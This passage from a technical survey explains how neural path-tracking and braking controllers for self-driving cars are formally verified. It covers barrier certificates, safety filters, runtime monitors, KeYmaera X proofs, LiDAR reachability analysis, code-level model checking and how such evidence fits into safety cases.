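where the prime here means "per metre travelled" and u is the curvature that the steering adds to that of the path, at most 0.31 per metre either way. The car must stay within the corridor and keep its heading error below 0.40 radians (23°).

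Under these equations, a car pointing outwards by θ radians needs θ/0.31 metres to straighten up. Its average heading over that distance is θ/2, so it drifts θ²/0.62 metres sideways, or 26 cm when θ is 0.40. A car that is still in the corridor but has less room than this will leave it, so the certificate has to account for this drift.

The small-angle approximation, which replaces sin θ with θ, makes little difference here, since the exact geometry on a straight path gives 25.5 cm instead of 25.8 cm. Leaving out speed is a bigger problem. The same 26 cm applies at any speed, although a fast car may slide and need much more room.

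The model also assumes the corridor has a constant width, which is least accurate when the car approaches an obstacle. Suppose the car is 10 cm left of the path and points 0.2 radians outwards. It will move another 6.5 cm outwards before it straightens out, reaching 16.5 cm from the path, so 30 cm of room to the left of the path is enough. If an obstacle comes into view and cuts that room to 15 cm, the car is outside any set that could be invariant, even though its position and heading have not changed. The proof does not cover a sudden narrowing like this, so the planner has to account for obstacles early enough to prevent it.

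The guarantee also requires the neural network that approximates the car under the backup controller to match the model exactly throughout the certified set. Clement and colleagues suggest relaxing this requirement by adding a margin, but they did not use one in their experiments. For example, if the predicted next state could be off by up to 0.01 and V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the verifier should check that V ≤ −0.02 at the predicted state instead of V ≤ 0. A margin for the network's error wouldn't cover the difference between the model and a real car, which also affects the filter's predictions.

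### Five simulated runs and a real track

Clement and colleagues first tested the filter in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator, with randomly placed obstacles and errors in the measured corridor and heading. The main controller was pure pursuit, a classical rule that steers towards a point on the path ahead, so the test did not involve a learned tracker. Steering commands took effect 0.11 s late, so the filter predicted where the car would be after the delay and checked the command from there. If the predicted state lay outside the certified set, the car braked.

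| Controller | Runs with a collision | Average share of steps with an intervention | Average smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit alone | 5 of 5 | 0% | −0.07 m |
| Backup alone | 4 of 5 | 100% | −0.04 m |
| Pure pursuit with the filter | 0 of 5 | 58.2% | 0.68 m |

A negative clearance means a collision. The five-to-nil result against pure pursuit is good evidence that the filter helps, because it would occur by chance less than once in 30 times if the filter made no difference. But five runs give very little information about how safe the filtered car is. A filter that fails in 45% of runs would still complete five in a row about one time in 20, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a collision.

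The table shows four collisions for the backup controller, although the certificate says that this controller never leaves the certified set once the car is inside. Either the car was outside the set in those runs or the conditions of the proof did not hold, for instance because the corridor narrowed. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why the filtered car did so well. Pure pursuit followed a path planned around the obstacles, and the braking, which is not part of the theorem, may have prevented some collisions. Clement and colleagues did not test the filter without braking, which would have separated these effects.

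An intervention rate of 58% (with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs) is also high for a filter that is supposed to step in only when necessary. The rate may be high partly because the certified set leaves out more than a third of the states that the backup can handle, so the filter rejects some harmless commands. A larger certified set would let the main controller drive more of the time.

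Clement and colleagues then put the same certificate on a physical RoboRacer car, on a track it had not driven before. Without obstacles, the filtered car stayed close to the path it took under pure pursuit. In a run with six obstacles, it passed all of them and returned towards the planned path. The planner chose which side to pass on, and the filter only accepted or replaced the steering commands. The run shows that the filter works in real time with real sensors, but a single run adds little evidence that it is safe.

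### Verifying the certificate during the drive

Both the monitor and the filter need a certificate that engineers have checked in advance, but checking it may take too long for a car with many state variables. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify the certificate only for states that the system could reach soon. This could greatly reduce the work, because a five-variable grid can have 10 billion points, while a single trajectory through it needs only about 100. Nobody knows the trajectory in advance, but the states the car could reach in a short time occupy a limited region.

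Their monitor works with any controller whose command limits are known. At each step it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead time. If this region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does no further checks at that step. Otherwise it finds the boundary of the ReLU network that serves as the certificate and follows it piece by piece, as Ren and colleagues do, checking the barrier condition on each piece within the reachable region. If any piece fails the condition, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

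The monitor must look far enough ahead to allow time for both the check and the fail-safe. Suppose it receives a new state every ε seconds, each check finishes within ε seconds, and the fail-safe needs h seconds to work. The result of a check that starts now arrives within ε seconds and must remain valid until the next result arrives, up to ε seconds later. The fail-safe must still have h seconds left at that point, so the monitor has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes 4 s to stop, so with ε = 0.1 s the lookahead is 4.2 s.

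Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite with six state variables approaching another satellite. With lookahead times of up to 20 s, the average check took less than 16 ms, well within the 100 ms control interval. An attempt to verify one of the certificates in advance had not finished after two hours. In 323 simulated runs, the monitor found violations in that certificate in 5 runs with a 4 s lookahead and in 164 with a 20 s lookahead. A faulty certificate can thus be good enough for most short stretches of a journey. The longer lookahead also produces more warnings about states the satellite would never have reached.

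A car is a harder case than a satellite. At 20 m/s, a car that can turn with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² could move about 40 m to either side in 4.2 s. If the monitor allows for every possible steering command, the reachable region includes the whole width of the road and much of the safety boundary, and most of the saving disappears. Bounding the commands the neural controller would actually give, as Lin and colleagues do, would make the region much smaller but add computation at every step.

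The 16 ms is also an average, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. Checks take longest near the boundary, where the region contains many flat pieces and a delay is most dangerous. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a fail-safe may come too late if the system is already about to leave the set.

### What the car should do when a check fails

When a check fails, the previous one is still valid for at least h seconds, so the car is not necessarily about to leave the road. The car should respond with an action it can finish in that time. If the current state lies in the certified set of a backup controller, the car should switch to that controller at once. Checking this takes a single evaluation of V, and the car can then keep driving at reduced speed while the main controller is out of use.

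If no backup covers the current state, the car has to stop. An ISO standard (2024) sets minimum requirements for these "minimal risk manoeuvres", including stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane. Stopping in a straight line needs no steering controller, but it works only on a straight road. From 20 m/s the car covers 40 m while it brakes, and on a bend with a radius of 100 m it would end up almost 8 m from its path. Stopping within the lane requires path tracking, the function whose certificate has just failed. Before the car goes on the road, engineers should therefore certify a simple tracker for braking along a bend from every speed at which the car might have to stop.

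The car can ask the driver to take over at the same time, but it should not wait for an answer. A fail-safe that relies on a human would need an h of about ten seconds, and the reachable region over that time is too large to check. The UK Government document notes that a car stopped in its lane endangers the traffic behind it, and treats stopping as a last resort. A monitor that stops the car whenever its bounds are too loose could therefore cause more accidents than it prevents, so engineers need to measure how often it raises false alarms on ordinary roads before they let it brake.

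## Comparison with formal verification of driving software

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) distinguishes verification from validation, which means checking whether the specification is the right one. For example, the toy car's proof verifies that the car stays within 82 cm of a straight path. Validation would mean checking whether 82 cm is narrow enough for a particular road.

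By this definition, bounding L_f B over a cell is also formal verification, as long as engineers know the car's equations. Other methods differ from region maps in what they examine, what property they prove and what engineers learn when the proof fails. They examine one or more of these:

- Program code. A tool reads the source code and proves, for instance, that no input makes a number overflow or a command exceed its limit.
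- Decision logic. The proof concerns a rule, such as when to brake, regardless of which program implements it.
- The closed loop. The proof concerns the motion of a car under a particular controller, as in a region map.

A proof about one of these does not carry over to the others. For example, code can be free of errors but implement a bad braking rule, or a programmer can make a mistake when coding a good rule. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* that most formal work on automated driving covers either the car's overall behaviour or its code, but not both.

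### A braking rule proved for every car

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, verified the braking decisions of a car that stays in its lane. A Nominal Controller, which can be any algorithm, outputs an acceleration command. A Safety Controller passes the command on if it is safe and otherwise brakes as hard as possible. A third component, Situation Assessment, supplies a critical position x_c, such as a stop line, and a critical speed v_c, which the car must never exceed at or beyond x_c. The steering filter of Clement and colleagues divides the tasks in the same way.

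Differential dynamic logic describes such a system as a short program in which some of the statements are differential equations. Here the program repeats three steps:

1. Pick any critical position that the car can still respect by braking fully, and any requested acceleration within fixed limits.
2. Let the Safety Controller accept the request or brake.
3. Let the car move according to x' = v and v' = a for any time up to T, the longest interval between two decisions.

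Step 1 leaves the choices open, so the proof has to cover all of them. It therefore applies to every Nominal Controller that respects the limits, including a neural network.

Selvaraj and colleagues carried out the proofs in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover. The user supplies an invariant, a condition that should stay true forever, and guides the prover in showing that it holds at the start, that one pass through the program preserves it, and that it implies the safety requirement. When the car has to stop at x_c, the invariant is

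x_c − x ≥ v² / (2b)

where b is the car's strongest braking. In words, the car always has enough room left to stop.

The invariant corresponds to the barrier function B = x_c − x − v²/(2b). Under full braking v' = −b, so L_f B = −v + v = 0 at every state. Qin and colleagues require a strictly positive L_f B, so their check could not certify this correct controller at any boundary point. KeYmaera X works with the formulas exactly, so it can prove the controller safe even though L_f B is zero. It also treats b, T and the acceleration limits as symbols, so one proof covers every car, whereas engineers must recompute a region map when the car changes.

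The five models differ in when the Safety Controller starts to brake:

| Model | Critical speed | The Safety Controller brakes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | the car could not stop in time after one more step at its maximum acceleration |
| 2 | any | the car could not slow down in time after such a step |
| 3 | zero | the car could not stop in time after one more step at the requested acceleration |
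| 4 | any | the car could not slow down in time after such a step |
| 5 | zero | stopping in time would take more deceleration than a set threshold |

For a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², with T = 0.1 s, Model 1 intervenes when less than 42.8 m remains. If the Nominal Controller is requesting gentle braking at 2 m/s², Model 3 intervenes only when less than 41.2 m remains. KeYmaera X proved that Model 3 never intervenes earlier than Model 1 or Model 5 for any parameters, whereas simulations could show this only for selected cases.

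The obvious formula for Model 3 turned out to be wrong. It adds the distance covered during the next step to the distance needed for full braking afterwards:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b)

Suppose a car is 20 cm from a stop line at 1 m/s, the Nominal Controller requests braking at 2 m/s², and T is 1 s (unrealistically long, to make the effect visible). With b = 5 m/s², the formula gives a required distance of 10 cm, so the Safety Controller accepts the request. But at the requested braking, the car needs 25 cm to stop, so it crosses the line at 0.45 m/s. The formula fails because the car stops halfway through the step, while the equations continue as if it then reversed to where it started. Selvaraj and colleagues fixed this by treating a stop within the step as a separate case.

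They also found that the faulty formula becomes provable if the model makes every step last exactly T seconds, because the proof then covers only the ends of steps. Such a proof is logically correct, but the model omits the moment when the car breaks the rule.

The models also made the conditions for safety explicit. The car must never roll backwards, which excludes some steep, slippery roads. The actuators must follow the requested acceleration exactly. Situation Assessment must always supply a critical position that leaves enough room to brake. Selvaraj and colleagues wrote such conditions down as requirements on the other components.

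Their own example of Situation Assessment shows why those components need proofs too. Its formula for the critical position adds the desired gap to the position of the object ahead, when it should subtract the gap. With a positive gap, the car would aim to stop beyond the object. The proof about the Safety Controller would still hold, because the mistake lies outside that component.

None of the five models includes steering. Selvaraj and colleagues leave combined steering and braking, as well as delays and disturbances, to future work.

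### Checking a neural network against the proof

A proof of this kind defines which commands are safe in each state, so it can serve as the specification for a neural network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this idea to one car following another on a straight highway lane. It proves that the cars never collide, however long the trip, if every command meets a certain condition. It then uses the verifier NCubeV to find all the regions of states in which a trained network violates that condition.

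The first network had 14,917 such regions, which took 3.6 hours to compute. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes when the car in front drove normally and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. In all 538 cases, braking would have prevented the crash.

A smaller network, then trained in traffic where other cars often braked hard, completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 violating regions, and simulations based on them produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. The test runs had revealed none of these failures, which is a strong reason to verify such networks as well as test them.

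The condition can also be used to filter out a network's unsafe commands. In 1,000 runs behind a braking vehicle, the car controlled by the first network crashed 99.6% of the time. It never crashed when a monitor replaced the network's unsafe commands.

The simulator moved the cars in coarse time steps, which caused a few crashes that seemed to contradict the theorem, because the car had braked fully from a state that the proof covers. These crashes disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues also found that the "brake" command in the simulator's original configuration only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. Qin and colleagues avoid such mismatches with the simulator by estimating the car's motion from the simulator itself, but the simulator's errors then carry over into their maps.

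### A racing car that steers by LiDAR

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verified neural networks that steer a small racing car directly from LiDAR, which measures distances along laser rays. These networks have to infer the car's position from those distances, whereas Qin and colleagues' controllers are given the distance and heading errors.

The car drives at constant throttle, at up to 2.4 m/s, through a corridor with right-angled turns. Ten times a second, the network chooses a steering angle of up to 15° left or right. The car starts in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the corridor. The claim is that it never comes within 30 cm of a wall in the first seven seconds, long enough to take the first turn and drive about halfway along the next stretch.

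The method is reachability analysis. A tool called Verisig takes the set of all starting states and computes a set that contains every state the car could reach a moment later, then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets includes a state too close to a wall, the claim is true.

The LiDAR makes verification difficult. Near a corner, a ray may hit any of several walls, and the tool must follow each possibility separately. When a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in the heading causes a large one in the measured distance. To keep the sets small, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting strip into slices 0.5 cm wide and tried narrower ones if the proof failed. They trained the networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3.

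| Training algorithm | Units in each of two layers | LiDAR rays | Controllers verified | Average time per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 69 min |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 79 to 144 min |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 63 to 99 min |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for 2 of its 100 slices | 199 min |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 64 or 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – |

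Multiplying the time per slice by the number of slices gives 42 to 115 hours of processor time for each verified controller with 21 rays, and almost two weeks for the one with 41 rays. An 80-core machine processed many slices at once. These totals are for only seven seconds of driving, with far fewer rays than the 1,081 in a full LiDAR scan. Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the time. The rest went to analyzing the car's motion and the LiDAR model, so a faster network verifier alone would help little.

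Ivanov and colleagues then put the twelve 21-ray controllers on a real car and gave each one ten runs in a corridor with most of its reflective surfaces covered and ten in the same corridor as it normally was. Adding up their results gives:

| Controllers | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, normal corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

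In the covered corridor, the unverified controllers did just as well as the verified ones, so the study's counts do not support its claim that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving there. In the normal corridor, the training algorithm mattered much more than verification. Controllers trained with TD3 completed 54 of 60 runs safely, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with DDPG. One of the verified DDPG controllers crashed in all ten of its runs.

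The proofs assume that every ray returns the correct distance, so the crashes do not refute them. A shiny surface can reflect a ray away from the sensor, and the LiDAR then reports open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but they could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

### How much of a driving stack has a proof

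A driving stack is all the software in a self-driving car, from interpreting sensor data to commanding the actuators. Even its conventional code has been hard to verify. In *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020) tried open-source model checkers, tools that systematically explore a program's possible executions, on C code for car controllers. These tools covered at most 20% of the requirements. A simple extension of one of them, CBMC, produced results for 63%, and a commercial tool covered 80%. The code came from open-loop models, so the results apply to the programs and not to the car's motion.

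*One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) connects the code to the car's motion. The method first computes a safe set of states, within which suitable commands can keep the car. CBMC then checks whether, from any state in the set, the actual cruise-control code can issue a command that takes the car out of it at the next step. As with the steering filter, checking one step is enough. CBMC also looks for programming errors such as integer overflows, which no barrier function can detect.

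Nenchev checked two cruise controllers, one based on MPC and one on a neural network, for three vehicles with control delays of 0.1 to 0.4 s. The check took minutes per vehicle. The result assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 1 m/s², but a car can brake about eight times as hard in an emergency stop.

Nenchev and colleagues extended the method to lane keeping, which is close to path tracking. Because steering and speed depend on each other, the proofs use contracts, in which the proof for one controller assumes a property that the other must guarantee. For a neural controller, the model checker examines the surrounding code and a dedicated verifier examines the network. The researchers checked seven types of cruise and lane-keeping controllers, each within minutes.

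At a higher level of the driving software, König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, verified the planner that decides when a highway pilot developed by Bosch and Cariad changes lane or brakes. Their tools automatically extract a model of the planner's logic from its C++ code and combine it with a model of three-lane traffic. A model checker searches the combined model for collisions. It found two safety-relevant errors in versions under development, which the engineers could replay in a simulator. The traffic model assumes perfect perception. It also excludes traffic behaviour that would cause a collision even if the car stayed in its lane and braked instantly at up to 8 m/s².

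In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied one component of Autoware, an open-source driving stack that researchers and companies use on real vehicles. The component steers and accelerates the car towards successive waypoints on the planned path. Autoware offers two steering methods for it, pure pursuit and MPC, and Ishii verified only pure pursuit.

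The component was too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove properties of a simpler model. In this model, the car stays within ε of an arc leading to the waypoint and arrives there at roughly the right speed. Ishii then recorded simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, and checked whether Autoware's commands met the model's conditions on each stretch.

With ε = 0.2 m and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, 84% of the stretches met all the conditions in a simple simulator and 77% in a more realistic one. The car reached the waypoint on all of these stretches. The theorem guarantees only that some sequence of commands would get the car there, so this result is good evidence about Autoware but not a proof. The guarantee did not apply to the other 16% and 23%. These figures resemble an uncertified share, except that they measure recorded driving rather than the boundary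 of a safe set and leave out several tasks that failed without producing any data.

Engineers have verified models or code for highway planning, cruise control, lane keeping and waypoint following, but in different systems and under different assumptions. König and colleagues state that they cannot model-check the full stack around their planner. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) explains several of the obstacles. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of interacting components. Suppliers often deliver components without revealing how they work. Perception depends on machine learning, whose outputs are uncertain, and is hard to specify precisely.

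### One claim put to four methods

The braking models of Selvaraj and colleagues do not include the car's sideways position, so engineers cannot use them to state or prove that the car stays within 1 m of the lane centre. The table therefore uses Ishii's steering model to represent differential dynamic logic.

| | Region map (Qin and colleagues) | Differential dynamic logic (Ishii) | Reachability (Ivanov and colleagues) | Code-level model checking (Nenchev and colleagues) |
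|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Kinematic or dynamic car, or a simulator | Kinematic car approaching a waypoint | Kinematic car with ideal LiDAR in a corridor | Simplified car, plus the controller's source code |
| Main assumptions | The estimated motion is accurate | Commands meet the model's conditions at every step | Known starting strip, constant throttle, correct rays | Bounded disturbances, and both controllers keep their contracts |
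| Answer | Certified and uncertified parts of the safety boundary | Proof for all parameter values and any length of drive | Proof for a fixed time, such as 7 s | Proof for any length of drive, or a counterexample |
| What a failed proof tells | Where the car may leave the safe set | Which formula remains unproved | Often only that the sets grew too large or time ran out | A state from which the code leaves the safe set |
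| Cost | About 1 to 7 hours of training, and many more cells with each extra variable | Expert work to find invariants | 42 to 115 processor hours with 21 rays | Minutes, plus computing the safe set |
| Perception | Left out | Left out | Ideal LiDAR only | At most a bounded error |
| Other drivers | Left out | Left out | Left out | Only the car ahead, in cruise control |
| Compiled code | Left out | Monitored in simulation, not proved | Left out | Source code only |

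Each method proves something slightly different. With a region map, engineers have to choose a safe set that lies within 1 m of the lane centre and certify its whole boundary. Ishii's model bounds the car's distance from an arc leading to the next waypoint, so engineers would have to add the largest gap between that arc and the lane centre. Reachability analysis covers only a limited time. To extend the proof, engineers could show that the car leaves each stretch of road in a state from which the proof for the next stretch starts. Ivanov and colleagues suggested dividing the problem in a similar way but did not try it.

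For a lane-keeping controller at moderate speed, code-level checking gives the strongest answer for the least computation if engineers can write down a trustworthy model of the car. A region map is more useful when they have only a simulator, or when the full proof fails and they need to know where. Region maps are no longer the only way to locate failures, because NCubeV also returns whole regions of violations, each with an example that engineers can simulate.

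None of the four columns covers the compiled program. Prebet and colleagues describe a tool, VeriPhy, that covers it for runtime monitors by generating code with provably correct arithmetic, but in their own experiments they used a Python version of the monitor without that guarantee.

### From certificates to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For cars, two standards shape this argument. According to Selvaraj and colleagues, ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctions and ISO 21448 addresses hazards from unintended behaviour. For example, a broken steering sensor falls under ISO 26262, while a controller that works as designed but runs wide on a wet bend falls under ISO 21448.

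The safety argument begins with the operational design domain, the conditions under which the automated driving system may operate, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers analyse the hazards within that domain, set safety goals, and break each goal down into requirements for individual components. A certificate is evidence for one of these requirements, and every assumption behind the certificate becomes a requirement for another component.

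The toy car's certificate supports the 1 m claim by guaranteeing 82 cm on a straight path, if the model is right. The guarantee still holds if the measured distance from the path is off by up to 10 cm, as long as the steering delay is no more than about 0.06 s at 2 m/s and the wheels can turn to 43°. The safety case therefore needs evidence from the localisation team that the measurement error stays within 10 cm, from the actuator supplier that the steering meets the delay and range limits, and from the planning team that the car uses this controller only on straight paths. If any of this evidence is missing, the proof is still correct but does not support the claim about the real car.

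Burgio and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning for components from different suppliers, because each supplier can state what its component assumes and guarantees without revealing how it works. They add that software should check the assumptions while the car is driving. Ishii's monitor checks assumptions on recorded data and is fast enough to run in the car. Perception is harder to include, because a camera system typically comes with an accuracy figure rather than a guarantee. Burgio and colleagues describe combining such figures into one for the whole system as an open problem.

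A region map suits ISO 21448 particularly well. König and colleagues summarise the standard's aim as minimising the number of known and unknown unsafe scenarios. A refuted cell is a known unsafe scenario, and an undecided cell may contain an unknown one. Engineers can address refuted cells by retraining the controller or restricting the operational design domain. The uncertified share is much less useful here because it is not a probability of failure.

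The standards encourage formal methods in general. Nenchev and colleagues write that ISO 26262 strongly recommends verifying the code in a vehicle, and according to Ishii, both standards recommend formal or quantitative assurance. But neither Ishii nor Selvaraj and colleagues cite a clause that requires a barrier certificate or makes one sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is the most directly relevant to a learned path tracker. Following any of these documents may not require a certificate, and having one may not be enough for compliance.

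UN rules can supply the property to prove. Nenchev and colleagues, for example, draw on ISO standards and UN regulations for requirements on distances, speeds and stability. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver ten seconds to take over, and a certificate could help show that the car keeps to its lane during that time. Regulators would also need road measurements showing that the real car behaves like the model.
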